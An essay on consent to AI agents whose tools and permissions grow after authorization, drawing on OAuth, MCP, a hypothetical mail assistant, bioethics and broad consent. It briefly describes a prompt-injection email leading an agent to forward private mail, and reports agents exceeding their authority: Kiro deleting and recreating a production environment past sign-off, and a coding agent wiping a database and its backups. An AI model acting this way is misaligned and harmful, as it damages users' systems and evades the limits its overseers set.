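# Consent to an AI agent whose powers grow after it has been authorized

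## How people authorize AI agents, and how the available actions grow afterwards

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending mail, editing files or buying goods, toward goals a person has set. These actions take effect directly, whereas a chatbot's answer has no effect until someone acts on it. The person who delegates to the agent, its user, has to authorize it before it can do anything in their accounts. A grant is one act of authorization together with the permission it creates, and its scope is the set of actions it covers.

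An agent's action space is everything it can do at a given moment with its tools, access rights and settings. It may match the scope of the user's grant at first, but the two often differ later because the companies behind agents keep adding functions, swapping models and changing settings. Growth in the action space is called a silent expansion when the user makes no new decision about it and gets either no notice or one too vague to act on. If the original grant does not cover the new actions, the user has to make a fresh decision, called re-consent.

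Most consent mechanisms don't account for an agent whose powers grow after it is authorized. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia in March 2026, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) describe existing models as treating consent as a single event, which is complete once a person has agreed and the service has acted. The problems they leave to future research include how oversight duties change when a developer updates an agent or someone connects it to new tools.

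### Connecting, approving and choosing a mode

To connect an AI assistant to Gmail, for example, the user opens the assistant's settings, picks Gmail from a list of apps and is sent to a Google sign-in page. Google lists the permissions the assistant would get and asks the user to approve them. If the user agrees, Google issues a token, a digital key that the assistant's software presents with each request, so the assistant never needs the user's password. This process follows a standard called OAuth. Google enforces the permissions on its own servers, so whoever holds the token cannot exceed them. However, Composio's *Is it safe to connect Claude to Gmail?*, a blog post by a company that sells integrations, warns that connectors often request more permissions than they need.

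Connecting the account gives the agent a set of tools, which are operations that outside software offers to an agent. Anthropic's *Gmail* page lists the tools available to Claude, the AI company's assistant, including ones for searching threads, creating a draft, replying, forwarding and sending a message. Anthropic says organizations can set individual tools, or whole classes of them, to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". For individual users, read-only tools start on "Always allow" and tools that write or delete start out needing approval, according to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*.

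While the agent works, the user may see permission prompts to allow or deny individual actions. In ChatGPT, the prompt is a card that names the app and the proposed action. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the user can decline, allow the action once, allow low-risk actions from now on, or, on some personal accounts, choose "Always allow". A user who chooses "Always allow" for one action also authorizes "supported future actions". The phrase does not specify whether these include kinds of action that the app acquires later.

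A permission mode sets how an agent's actions are approved for a whole session. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a Manual mode, in which it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. It also has an auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place, according to Anthropic's documentation.

These controls are layered, and changing one does not change the others. For example, OpenAI notes that tightening ChatGPT's permission setting does not disconnect the app or revoke access to the provider account, so the token still grants the same access as before.

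### How an agent learns which tools it has

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard that gives agents and outside services a common way to describe tools. The project's July announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits. This figure counts downloads by programmers and their machines, not people who use agents.

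A company that wants agents to work with its service runs an MCP server. The assistant's software, called the client, requests a list of tools from the server. For each tool, the server returns a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and an input schema, which is a machine-readable description of the arguments (values) the tool accepts. A drafting tool might take two arguments, the thread to answer and the text of the answer. The language model picks a tool from the list and fills in its arguments, and the client sends the call to the server, which carries it out. If the company later adds a third argument for a recipient's address, the tool becomes more powerful but keeps the same name.

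The Model Context Protocol specification allows servers to change the tools they offer at any time and recommends that they notify clients that have subscribed to such updates. These notices go to the client software, and whether a person sees them depends on how developers built the client. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and it does not prescribe how to involve the user.

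### Competence, affordance and authority

An agent can become more powerful in several ways, and conflating them causes much confusion. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes competence, affordance and authority as groundwork for a formal model of when an authorization remains valid after a change. Competence is what the agent can infer or plan. Affordance is what its software lets it attempt, such as calling a "send" tool. Authority is what the surrounding system permits it to do on the user's behalf. However capable its model is, an agent cannot send anything if it has no sending tool or if Google rejects the tool's calls.

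The permissions a user grants can differ greatly from the actions an agent can take, as they did with Claude's Gmail connector. Anthropic's *Claude for Gmail* (2025) described a connector for searching, reading and drafting, with no mention of sending. Google's sign-in screen nonetheless listed permission to send. Fyxer, an email software vendor, wrote at the time that Anthropic had not enabled sending, so Claude never used the permission. The mismatch probably arose because Google bundles its permissions. Among the main ones Composio lists, every permission that allows drafting also allows sending. Users had therefore granted the Google permission needed for sending before Claude could send, and when Anthropic later added that function, Google may have had no reason to ask them again.

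Users who clicked through that screen formally agreed to sending, but the company had also told them that sending was off. It would be odd to ignore that when deciding what they agreed to.

### Routes of growth

Users rarely see an action space grow in one visible jump. The usual routes are these:

- A new tool. Schoon, in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, reported in August 2026 that the Gmail connector had gained the ability to send, until then a notable omission.
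- A wider argument on an old tool. Suppose a file tool that accepted paths inside one project folder begins to accept any path on the disk. Its name and description can stay exactly as they were.
- A new integration. OpenAI added connectors for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts to ChatGPT. Once a user enables them, ChatGPT draws on them automatically when they seem relevant, according to BetaNews' *ChatGPT now integrates with Gmail, Google Calendar and Contacts*. The user does make a decision here, though it may be a decision about the calendar alone, with no thought for what mail and calendar allow in combination.
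- A changed default. In March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code asked by default before every file write and shell command. Auto mode has since become the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions. The first time this happens a user sees a one-time notice, Anthropic states, and people who had chosen another mode in their own settings generally keep it.
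- A new model. The provider replaces the model behind the assistant and leaves every connected account in place. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, BetaNews reported, it gave some users the option of an older model, after a backlash over updates that had offered no such choice.
- A new phase of the task. A coding agent that has been editing and testing on a laptop moves on to pushing its changes to a shared repository. Zhang and Zhang point out that the model, its software and its tools can be identical to the last bit before and after, while the consequences of the next action are quite different.
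- An old approval carried into a new task. Someone clicks "Always allow" while an agent files holiday receipts, and months later the same approval lets the agent edit the family budget in the same app.

A new model mainly raises competence. New tools, or tools that accept a wider range of arguments, raise affordance. A new integration usually also raises authority, because it brings another access token. A changed default raises only authority, because the surrounding software now allows actions it used to hold for the user's approval. A new phase or a carried-over approval may involve no software change. The old decision is then applied to a situation the user did not have in mind, and anyone who monitors only tool lists and version numbers will miss this.

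### Ana's assistant

In a hypothetical case, Ana connects her mailbox to an AI assistant and lets it read her mail and draft replies. The drafting tool takes an email thread and the text of a reply, and saves the reply in her drafts folder. Because drafts stay there until she sends them herself, she sets the tool to run without asking her first.

Two months later, the company behind the assistant updates the tool so that it can also send the thread to any email address the agent enters. The tool keeps its name, Ana's "run without asking" setting still applies to it, and Google's token still works. Nobody asks Ana to approve the change. At most, she sees a line in the release notes about improved email handling.

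The update left the agent's competence unchanged but expanded its affordance by adding one field to the tool's input schema. The agent's authority grew too, although nobody changed a permission, because the software treats the tool as one Ana has already approved. Before the update, a stranger who hid instructions for the agent in an email (an attack called prompt injection) could at worst have made it produce a strange draft through this tool. Now the same email might cause the agent to send Ana's correspondence with her doctor to the stranger.

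Whether her grant covers sending depends on how we describe it. It does if she authorized the use of the tool, but not if she authorized the drafting of replies, even if the tool now allows sending. Both descriptions fit what she did on the first day, when they covered the same actions.

Anthropic's real update was milder than the one in Ana's case. It added sending as a separate set of tools, and according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks by default before it sends, replies or forwards, except in Auto mode. In Auto mode, Claude can take these actions without asking unless an automated check flags them or the user's organization requires approval. Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss risky actions.

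### Documented incidents

Public records include real cases of grants that reached further than people intended. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, collected and classified documented failures between people and agents. The researchers began with two public repositories of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records. They searched for 98 agent products by name, for the repositories' own "agentic" tag, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. This gave them 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. They then checked each record against its news sources and dropped 255 in which the system was not an agent, no failure or harm had occurred, or the harm had arisen somewhere other than between the agent and the people using or encountering it, which left 695.

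The researchers sorted the incidents into twelve kinds of failure, and an incident could fall under more than one. They also coded the agent's autonomy as low if the user took part in each contribution the agent made, and high if the agent led and the user only delegated, approved or watched. The category closest to Ana's problem is overextension of delegated authority, in which permissions or decisions that users delegated for one purpose gradually extend into broader activities. It includes 44 incidents, 16 with low autonomy and 28 with high autonomy.

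One of the 28 involves Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In December 2025, an engineer at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, assigned Kiro to fix a bug, and the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access. According to Wang and colleagues, that access let it bypass the two-person sign-off normally required for production changes. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment, and an AWS service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

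Amazon disputes this account and blames user error. It says a misconfigured role caused the event, that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that only one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions was affected. It also denies a second outage that the researchers mention. The sign-off is in some doubt too, because AWS made peer review mandatory only afterwards, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarizes reporting by the Financial Times. Amazon also lists such review among the safeguards it added. The case is still relevant under Amazon's version, because a misconfigured role is an error about authority, and in both accounts the agent acted with a level of access that nobody had deliberately chosen for it.

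A second incident is closer to Ana's, although Wang and colleagues classify it differently, as a failure that leaves no time to intervene. A coding agent working for a company called PocketOS used a token issued for managing internet domains. The token also allowed the agent to delete production data. During a routine task, the agent deleted the company's production database and every volume-level backup in roughly nine seconds.

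The 44 cases are therefore not a count of silent expansions, since some involve no growth. In one, the owners of more than 20,000 code repositories had made them private or deleted them, but Microsoft's Copilot kept returning their cached content. Cases like PocketOS, where a permission was wider than its purpose from the start, can fall into other categories.

The figures also do not show how common any of this is. The repositories contain only what became public, so they probably overrepresent severe outcomes, consumer products and incidents covered by English-language journalism, and nobody knows how many grants ran without trouble. Wang and colleagues also checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records their search had excluded and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that it is missing about 230. They draw no conclusion from the sizes of the categories, and the split of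 28 to 16 does not show that autonomy makes overextension more likely, since the high-autonomy incidents are mostly from recent years, when agents were more capable. Silent expansion is especially likely to go unrecorded, because if Ana's drafting tool could send her mail to anyone for six months but never did, there would be no incident to report.

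## What informed consent to delegate requires, and how far it reaches

Ana's grant can be described in two ways, and she has a complaint about the update under only one of them. Philosophers have long argued over how to choose between such descriptions, mostly with medicine in mind. Their usual case is a patient who agrees to something a doctor will do once, and soon. The medical theory needs some adapting for an AI agent, which acts many times over many months and chooses its actions as it goes.

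### The elements of informed consent

Bioethicists commonly break informed consent into five elements: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, competence and authorization. In their encyclopedia article *Informed Consent*, Beauchamp and Faden (1995) accept such a list as a description of the parts of informed consent, but not as a definition. They object most to treating disclosure as the whole of consent, which they find doctors tend to do. When Louis Harris and Associates asked American physicians in 1982 what informed consent meant to them, only 26 percent mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment. On a related question, 9 percent mentioned the patient making a choice or stating a preference.

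In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) distinguish two senses of informed consent, which they call autonomous authorization and effective consent. A person gives an autonomous authorization when she intentionally authorizes someone to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. She gives effective consent when her approval satisfies the rules of the institution or the law, whatever those are. A thoughtful sixteen-year-old can give an autonomous authorization but fail the hospital's age rule, while a tired adult who signs a form without reading it can give effective consent without autonomously authorizing anything. Faden and Beauchamp think autonomous authorization should be the benchmark for judging the rules, though they let institutions also weigh cost and efficiency.

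A Google sign-in screen is good at collecting effective consent. Google can show that Ana clicked to approve and which permissions the page listed, but not whether she meant to authorize them or was just trying to finish the setup.

### Consenting to another's future choices

A surgeon can describe an operation beforehand, but nobody can describe the replies an assistant will draft for Ana next spring, because they depend on mail she hasn't received. Disclosure therefore has to describe kinds of action: whether the agent can send, spend or delete, which accounts it can reach, and whether the company may add to the list later. How much of this the company has to tell her depends on the standard of disclosure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives three from medical law: what professionals conventionally mention, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and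 what this patient would find pertinent given her own values. If software companies conventionally disclose such things in a line of the release notes, the first standard requires almost nothing. The second requires more, because a reasonable user would surely want to know that a tool she had exempted from approval could gain new powers and keep the exemption.

Philosophers disagree about how much a person must understand to give consent. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defends a minimal view, on which she must know that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what the other party wants her to permit. The last requires both parties to share an understanding of how the boundaries between them will change. Tom Dougherty asks for more. According to *Contentment is not consent*, an article on the liberty of disabled people, he holds that she must also understand the risks,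 benefits and alternatives. Ana passes the minimal test for drafting, but if she has never heard of prompt injection, she may fail Dougherty's test even for that. She fails both tests for sending mail, because she did not understand that she was authorizing an agent to do it.

Delegation may still meet such tests even though people delegate to avoid having to know everything, because ignorance undermines consent less when the person is aware of it. Some philosophers cited in the Stanford entry hold that a person's consent remains valid if she knows her understanding is poor and prefers to go ahead anyway. This view fits a user who tells an agent to get a refund by whatever honest means it likes, but not Ana, who thought she knew what the drafting tool did.

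Voluntariness rules out coercion, which, according to the Stanford entry, philosophers mostly take to mean threatening a person with a serious loss if she refuses. A take-it-or-leave-it offer of software is not normally a threat, but timing can change this. On one view in the same entry, consent falls short of voluntary only if the offer itself unfairly narrows the person's options. A company that offers drafting and sending as a package on the first day takes nothing from Ana. If the company instead tells her to accept sending or lose both two months later, when she has arranged her work around the drafts, she would lose something she already had by refusing. Whether that is unfair depends on what the company had led her to expect.

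A delegator's competence is mostly the ability to judge which tasks she can safely leave to the agent and to notice when they go wrong. Ana doesn't need to know how a mail server works, but she needs more of this ability as the stakes rise. The reference entry *The Scope of Consent* gives the example of a person with dementia who is competent to let a neighbour into the house but not to make large financial decisions. Similarly, someone may be able to delegate a calendar but not an investment account, so an update that takes an agent from one to the other raises the question of competence again.

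Authorization is the element of informed consent most easily lost when an agent's powers grow. Beauchamp and Faden hold that authorizing requires more than acquiescing or yielding, and they criticize the idea that a patient's silence after a disclosure could amount to informed consent. A user who reads the release notes and does nothing may have understood them, but she has not yet authorized the agent's new powers.

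### Three accounts of scope

Even if Ana's original grant had every element it needed, we still have to settle which actions it permits. Dougherty weighs three answers in his book *The Scope of Consent* (2021). Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, explains them by asking whether a friend may bring a dog if the owner of a summer house tells the friend to stay there.

On the mental account, the friend may bring the dog if and only if the owner meant to release the friend from the duty not to. This view is appealing because it leaves people in control of their own boundaries. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, defend the underlying idea that consent is an attitude and can exist without anyone expressing it. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, holds instead that consent must show in behaviour before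 it can release anyone from a duty.

The successful communication account adds a condition. The owner must intend to permit the dog, and the friend must correctly interpret the owner's behaviour as giving that permission. This is because consent is supposed to guide what other people do, and it can't guide them if it isn't communicated to them.

Both accounts make the consent-giver's intention necessary, which Dougherty thinks is a mistake. Woodard illustrates the objection with a homeowner who tells a friend, "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever. The friend has a Labrador. The homeowner intended to permit only a dog that doesn't exist. Yet the Labrador seems welcome, even if the homeowner privately wanted no Labradors in the house, because the public meaning of the words outweighs what the homeowner intended.

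Dougherty's own answer is the evidential account, built on what he calls the Due Diligence Principle. *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (Ichikawa 2022) quotes the principle in full. Under it, an action falls within the scope of someone's consent at a given time if she has consented and not revoked her consent, and if the evidence at that time sufficiently supports reading her as having intended her behaviour to cover the action. The evidence must support this reading both as it stands and as it would stand if the person receiving consent had made the inquiries he ought to make. Conventions, context and past dealings can all count as evidence, provided both sides must reasonably accept that they bear on the interpretation. How strong the evidence has to be depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be.

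On all three accounts, Ana did not authorize the tool to send email. She did not intend to permit it. She accepted the company's offer of a tool that saved drafts, so nobody communicated anything about sending. The evidence also suggests that she did not authorize it, since her choice to let the tool run without asking her made sense only because a draft can't leave her mailbox. Misreading her has serious consequences, and the company could have removed any doubt by asking her.

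The accounts lead to different verdicts if Ana instead typed "deal with my routine mail" while thinking only of drafts. On the mental account, the agent is not permitted to send a reply confirming a dentist's appointment, but on the evidential account it probably is, because dealing with routine mail ordinarily includes answering it. The second verdict seems right, and it makes users partly responsible for how they phrase broad instructions.

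Real grants are often less clear than either version. With Claude's Gmail connector, Google's permission screen and Anthropic's product description conflicted on whether it could send email. Dougherty gives no source of evidence automatic priority, so the Google screen does not take precedence just because it is the formal document. Anthropic's description is good evidence of what its customers thought they were allowing.

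Woodard objects that the evidential account offers poor guidance, because applying it means weighing conventions, personal history, stakes and the burden of inquiry, and the two parties will often disagree about all of these. The objection is serious when the parties are friends, but it has less force when a company shows a million users the same screen, since the evidence is then nearly the same for everyone and the company wrote most of it.

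Ichikawa's objection is more serious here. If the evidence must support reading the patient as willing, then a foreign-trained doctor working among xenophobic patients has to find out whether each of them objects to foreign training. Otherwise the operation is an assault, even on a patient who doesn't mind. Model replacements raise the same difficulty, because some users would object to a new model and the company can't tell which. On a strict reading, the swap therefore exceeds everyone's consent. Ichikawa prefers to distinguish acting without consent from being careless about whether one has it. A company that swaps models without checking may have had a given user's consent and still have treated her with too little care. This description is more believable, and it gives the company a reason to ask in doubtful cases without making every change made without asking a violation.

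Replacing the model also raises the question of who received the consent. *Consent as a compositional act*, which builds on work by the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, treats consent as having a specific giver, content and recipient. Permission for one person to enter a house does not extend to another. If the recipient of Ana's grant is the model, a replacement model has no permission at all. But consent releases someone from a duty, and the party with duties to Ana is more plausibly the company than its software. In that case the recipient stays the same when the model changes, and Ana's complaint, if she has one, must concern what the agent now does.

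### Consent under a description

O'Neill (2001) argues in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that consent is always directed at some description of an action and does not automatically extend to the action's logical implications, consequences or more specific aspects. In *Some limits of informed consent*, O'Neill illustrates this with events at Alder Hey Hospital in Liverpool, where some parents had consented to the removal of tissue from their children and objected when they learned that doctors had removed organs. Although organs consist of tissue, the parents had not consented to the removal of organs, and O'Neill says that they were right as a point of logic.

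Ana could say much the same. When she chose the setting, she understood it as "let the drafting tool run without asking." After the update, the same setting also means "let a tool that can mail my correspondence to anyone run without asking," which is not the description she chose it under.

Taken strictly, though, the argument would mean that no one could ever permit anything, since every action has features that the person permitting it doesn't know about. The reference entry on scope gives the example of a patient who lets a clinician take blood, not knowing that the syringe comes from Scotland. She did not agree to a Scottish syringe, but the clinician does not wrong her by using one. The entry concludes that agreeing and permitting are different, because we can agree only to what we know about but can permit an action that has any number of features we don't know about.

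We need a way to tell which unknown features matter to consent. According to the entry, it isn't enough to ask whether the person would have refused had she known, because people can regret a choice without undoing their consent. In its example, a woman agrees to casual sex with a man who then pesters her for weeks. She did consent, even though she would have refused had she foreseen the pestering.

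A better test starts from another observation in the entry, that a person can make an exception to one of her rights but not to the others. Reading Ana's mail without permission would wrong her, but she gave permission. Passing the mail to a stranger would breach her confidentiality, which she did not permit. A better spelling checker in the drafting tool breaches no additional right. Permission is also limited to particular objects, so permission to borrow a car does not cover a catapult, and permission to open one folder does not cover the whole disk. The test won't settle every case, since people disagree about which rights they have over their data, but it explains why the sending field matters and the Scottish syringe does not.

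### Does a new action always fall outside an old grant?

There is a short argument that every new power needs new consent:

1. A grant permits only the actions within its scope.
2. The scope of a grant is complete when the user makes it and does not grow afterwards.
3. The user neither intended nor communicated permission for an action that did not yet exist.
4. So the grant does not cover that action.

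The first premise is close to a definition, but it implies less than it seems to. An action outside the scope may be acceptable on other grounds, as emergency treatment without consent is, and one inside it may still be wrong, because Ana can waive only the duties that others owe to her. Her mailbox contains other people's news, and her permission to forward a letter does not settle her sister's objection to forwarding it.

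The third premise carries most of the weight, and as it stands it is false. People permit actions that don't exist yet whenever they permit anything. Someone who lends a camera has no idea which pictures the borrower will take, and the borrower needn't ring up before each one. The reference entry calls such consent "open-but-bounded". It compares it to a request for five red apples, which many different handfuls would satisfy and no green apple would. (Medical researchers rely on the same feature when they ask donors to permit studies that nobody has planned.)

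Suppose a user tells an agent to "handle my travel". A year later a railway starts letting agents buy its tickets, and the agent gains a tool for doing so that didn't exist when she gave the instruction. Buying a train ticket for a trip she wants to make is clearly part of handling travel, so she would have little reason to complain that she had never heard of the tool. If the agent instead gained the power to take out a loan and used it to pay for the trip, she would have a real complaint. Whether her consent covers an action depends on whether the action is of a kind that her instruction described, not on whether the tool is new.

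A general grant of permission has limits even when its wording seems to set none. In *Beatty v. Cullingworth*, an English case of 1896, a surgeon had removed both of a patient's ovaries when only one was known to be diseased. He argued that the patient had left the operation in his hands and that what he did was necessary. *Patients' Consent to Operations*, a commentary from that year, congratulated him on winning, although it accepted that the patient had felt a great objection to the idea. Under any of the three accounts, an objection she had made clear to him would have limited the general permission. Similarly, an agent told "Handle my travel, but don't book me on night flights" has no permission to book a night flight, however necessary it finds one.

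The third premise should therefore be that the user's grant, properly interpreted, did not describe an action of this kind. This is true of sending in Ana's case and false of the train ticket. The new wording also fixes a gap in the original argument, which reached its conclusion by assuming that scope depends on what the giver intended or communicated. Anyone who accepts the evidential account denies that assumption.

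On Dougherty's account, the second premise is not strictly true either, though it looks safer than the first. Under his principle, the scope of consent depends on what the evidence supports at the time of the action, and that evidence can change after consent is given. Ichikawa finds the result strange. If a patient agrees to a procedure in halting English and the doctor then looks into how the patient speaks, a biopsy can come within the scope of the consent even though the patient has done nothing more.

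If scope can grow that way, a company might try to enlarge it by sending a notice. Suppose the company emails Ana about the sending feature a month ahead and hears nothing. It could argue that her silence is evidence of what she originally meant. But her silence in the third month is very weak evidence of her intention in the first, and she would be just as silent if she hadn't opened the email. The company could instead argue that her silence is itself a new consent. That argument doesn't challenge the second premise, because it relies on a second grant rather than a larger first one.

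Silence can amount to consent where convention treats it that way. The Stanford entry gives the example of a patient who sees a nurse approach with a syringe and doesn't protest. Where no such convention exists, critics regard inferring consent from silence as a fiction. O'Neill thinks the argument is "too capacious" because it could count people as consenting to everything they haven't opposed, when they may not have noticed it, or may be idle or cynical. For Ana's silence to count, she would at least have to notice the change, understand it, have an easy way to refuse, and know that the company will take silence as consent. Her continued use of the drafting tool adds little evidence of consent, because wanting drafts already gives her a reason to use it.

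The scope of consent can also shrink with time. The reference entry describes someone who agrees to a kiss, after which the other person leaves and returns twenty years later to claim it. Ana's approval for filing holiday receipts may similarly expire once the receipts are filed, but the software has no record of why she gave it.

### Gemini and the activity setting

Google's AI assistant, Gemini, can operate other apps on an Android phone. A setting called Gemini Apps Activity determines whether Google keeps a log of the user's prompts. While it is on, Google can use the prompts to improve its products and human reviewers may read them, according to 9to5Google's *No, Gemini is not making a ‘concerning’ privacy change*. Until Google changed this in 2025, switching the setting off also disabled the integrations with Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and Utilities, so a user who refused the log could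 not ask Gemini to place a call, send a text or set a timer.

In late June 2025 Google emailed Android users to say that Gemini would soon be able to help them use Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and Utilities, "whether your Gemini Apps Activity is on or off". The change would start rolling out automatically on July 7. Malwarebytes' *No thanks* (2025) reproduces the email, in which Google begins by saying it has "made it easier for Gemini to interact with your device". People who did not want the features could turn them off on the Apps settings page, and any they had already turned off would "remain off".

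Many readers could not tell what Google's email about Gemini meant for them. Android Authority's *You're not alone* (2025) criticized the email for giving no steps for opting out and for linking to a privacy page that reportedly explained little. Users could disconnect each app, though, by opening the Gemini app, tapping their profile picture and choosing "Apps", as Android Authority's *Google clears the air about that Gemini email* (2025) later explained.

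Google said the change favoured privacy. Previously, people who wanted Gemini to send a WhatsApp message had to keep the activity setting on and let Google save their prompts. The change let them use the integration with the setting off. Google said it would then store their chats for up to 72 hours, but would not have them reviewed or use them to improve its models unless the user sent feedback. This is an improvement for someone who wants to dictate texts without keeping a log of them, and 9to5Google defended the change on those grounds.

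Some of the people who switched the setting off surely had not refused the integrations. A user who disliked the idea of strangers reading her prompts refused the log and lost the integrations as a side effect. O'Neill's point about descriptions applies to refusals too, so refusing the log was not refusing the integrations. Another user may have known about the side effect and switched the setting off to keep Gemini out of her messages, and she did refuse the integrations. The two cases differ on the mental account, but Google would have seen the same setting for both.

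On the communication and evidential accounts, Google can fairly argue that turning off the activity switch did not express a refusal of the integrations, because the switch's name and description were about activity records. But a user whose integrations were already disabled had no reason to look for the separate app switches, which were the proper place to refuse. This weakens Google's argument, since leaving those switches alone is poor evidence that she was willing. The email added to the problem by promising that features already off would "remain off". Google apparently meant the individual app connections, but a user whose apps had stopped working because of the activity setting could easily think the promise applied to her.

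Even if she had refused nothing, she might not have consented. *Contentment is not consent* stresses that dissent is not simply the reverse of consent, and that an objection carries weight even when the objector could not have given valid consent. This is a reason to read an ambiguous "off" cautiously. Google could have left the integrations off for everyone in this group and told people they could now turn them on. Those who wanted the integrations would have lost a few seconds. Instead, those who didn't want them had to understand a confusing email and then find a menu.

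The harm was probably modest, because the integrations exist to carry out requests. When a user tells Gemini to text her sister, she issues a directive, which Dougherty counts as a way of giving consent. Her request covers that text but not the connection to her messages, which Google had made available before she asked for anything.

Google has since renamed the setting "Keep Activity". As of July 2026, Google says on its help page that turning it off leaves Utilities, Phone and Messages available but blocks Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Maps and several other services. A user can therefore still keep Gemini out of her mail by turning the setting off. If Google ever separates Gmail from the setting as well, it will again have to decide whether a user who turned it off meant to refuse Gemini access to her mail or only to refuse the activity log.

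## Agreeing in advance to actions not yet known

The company behind Ana's assistant could have tried to avoid the dispute by asking her, on the first day, to accept the drafting tool "and any features we add later". If she had agreed, she would in some sense have consented to sending. Medical researchers have debated for decades whether such consent is valid, because people give blood or tissue for one study and scientists think of other uses for it years later.

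### Specific, broad, blanket and dynamic consent

Specific consent covers one described study and rules out later research the person could not foresee when she agreed. Blanket consent puts no restrictions on future use of her sample. *‘It is an entrustment’*, an article on genomic research in sub-Saharan Africa, places broad consent between the two. Broad consent lets researchers use a sample for studies that nobody has planned yet, provided that some system of oversight is in place.

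Writers disagree about what distinguishes broad consent from blanket consent. In the definition just given, the later research can be "of any kind at any time", so oversight is the only limit. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts*, an interview study on the reuse of medical data, also describes limits on content, such as a ban on commercial or genetic studies. The disagreement matters for AI agents because broad consent limited only by oversight becomes blanket consent when there is no oversight.

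Dynamic consent lets participants revise their choices over time, usually through a website, while researchers keep them informed about the study. Some writers use the term more narrowly, to mean asking participants again before every new use.

| Kind of consent | What the person permits at the start | What happens when a new use comes up | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | One described study | Researchers ask again | "Draft a reply to this email" |
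| Broad | Described kinds of research, or any research under oversight | A committee checks that the use fits | "Add tools that help me draft" |
| Blanket | Any use | Nothing | "Add any features you like" |
| Dynamic | Whatever she selects from a list of options | She hears about it and can change her selections | A settings page with notices |

### The US rules on broad consent

In the United States, the Common Rule governs research on people that federal agencies conduct or support. According to *Understanding Broad Consent* (Maloy and Bass, 2020), researchers used to either get consent for the particular study or ask an institutional review board, the committee that approves such research, to waive consent. A revision that took effect in January 2019 added a third option, broad consent. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) allows broad consent only for storing, maintaining and reusing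 identifiable information and biological specimens, so nobody can use it to agree to experimental drugs or operations that researchers have yet to devise.

Researchers who ask a participant for broad consent must describe the types of research that may follow, in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit them. They must also tell her which data or specimens they might use, whether they might share them and with what types of institution, and how long they might store and use them, which may be indefinitely. Unless they plan to tell her about each study, they must warn her that they won't, and that she might have refused consent to some of them. A review board cannot drop any of these requirements, and if she refuses broad consent, it cannot later waive the need for her consent to the same storage and reuse.

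The warning that she might have refused some of the studies is unusually frank. A software company following the same rule would have to write something like "We will add features without describing them to you, and you might have refused some of them."

Under the exemption for such research, a review board must also confirm that the person gave broad consent and that each later study falls within its scope (Congressional Research Service, 2017). This takes careful record-keeping. The University of Oregon does not offer broad consent, and its *Broad Consent* page cites the need for a "sophisticated tracking system" as a reason. Record-keeping would be much easier for a company that already stores every user's settings.

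### When researchers have to go back to people

The Common Rule also requires an ordinary consent form to state, where appropriate, that researchers will give participants "significant new findings" that emerge during the study and may relate to their willingness to continue. A broad consent form need not include this promise, so a person who gives broad consent may never receive it.

The US health secretary's advisory committee on research (SACHRP) has considered how researchers should keep the promise. SACHRP's *New Information Provided to Previously Enrolled Research Subjects* (2020) notes that the regulations never use the word "re-consent", and that telling participants about new findings differs from asking them to confirm that they want to stay in the study. SACHRP reserves the word for a complete new consent process that replaces the first. Researchers can also use simpler methods,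 such as an addendum to the consent form or a conversation noted in the file.

Under SACHRP's guidance, researchers should tell participants news that may affect their willingness to continue, and review boards should consider what a reasonable person would find important. The examples that HHS, the US health department, publishes with the guidance include new risks, an increase in known risks, smaller expected benefits, heavier burdens and new alternative treatments. Researchers need not tell existing participants that the study will now recruit people up to the age of 70 instead of 60. SACHRP leaves the review board to decide whether news calls for notice or full re-consent. The board should weigh the nature and urgency of the news and pick the least burdensome method that fits. The international guidelines SACHRP quotes, from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences,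 are stricter and require researchers to renew consent whenever the conditions or procedures of a study change substantively. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, still applies SACHRP's framework in *Communicating New Information to Participants* (2026).

Under SACHRP's standard, the company could improve Ana's spelling checker without telling her. A sending function would create a new risk for her, so the company would at least have to tell her about it, and a careful board would probably want her signature. The company would also have to tell her about a replacement model that followed hidden instructions more often than the old one, even if every tool stayed the same, because a known risk would have increased.

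### What people answered when researchers asked again

The best-known re-consent exercise took place at Group Health, a non-profit health system in Seattle, among people in a long-running study of ageing and dementia. NIH had begun to require the researchers it funded to deposit genetic data in a federal database, dbGaP. The participants had agreed to let the investigators share data with their colleagues, but not to deposit it in a federal database, so the review board told the researchers to ask for consent again. *Respecting Autonomy Over Time* (Wallace, Gourna and colleagues, 2015), a review of re-consent exercises, reports that the researchers contacted 1,340 people, of whom 1,159 (86 percent) agreed, 152 (11 percent) declined and 29 were found ineligible.

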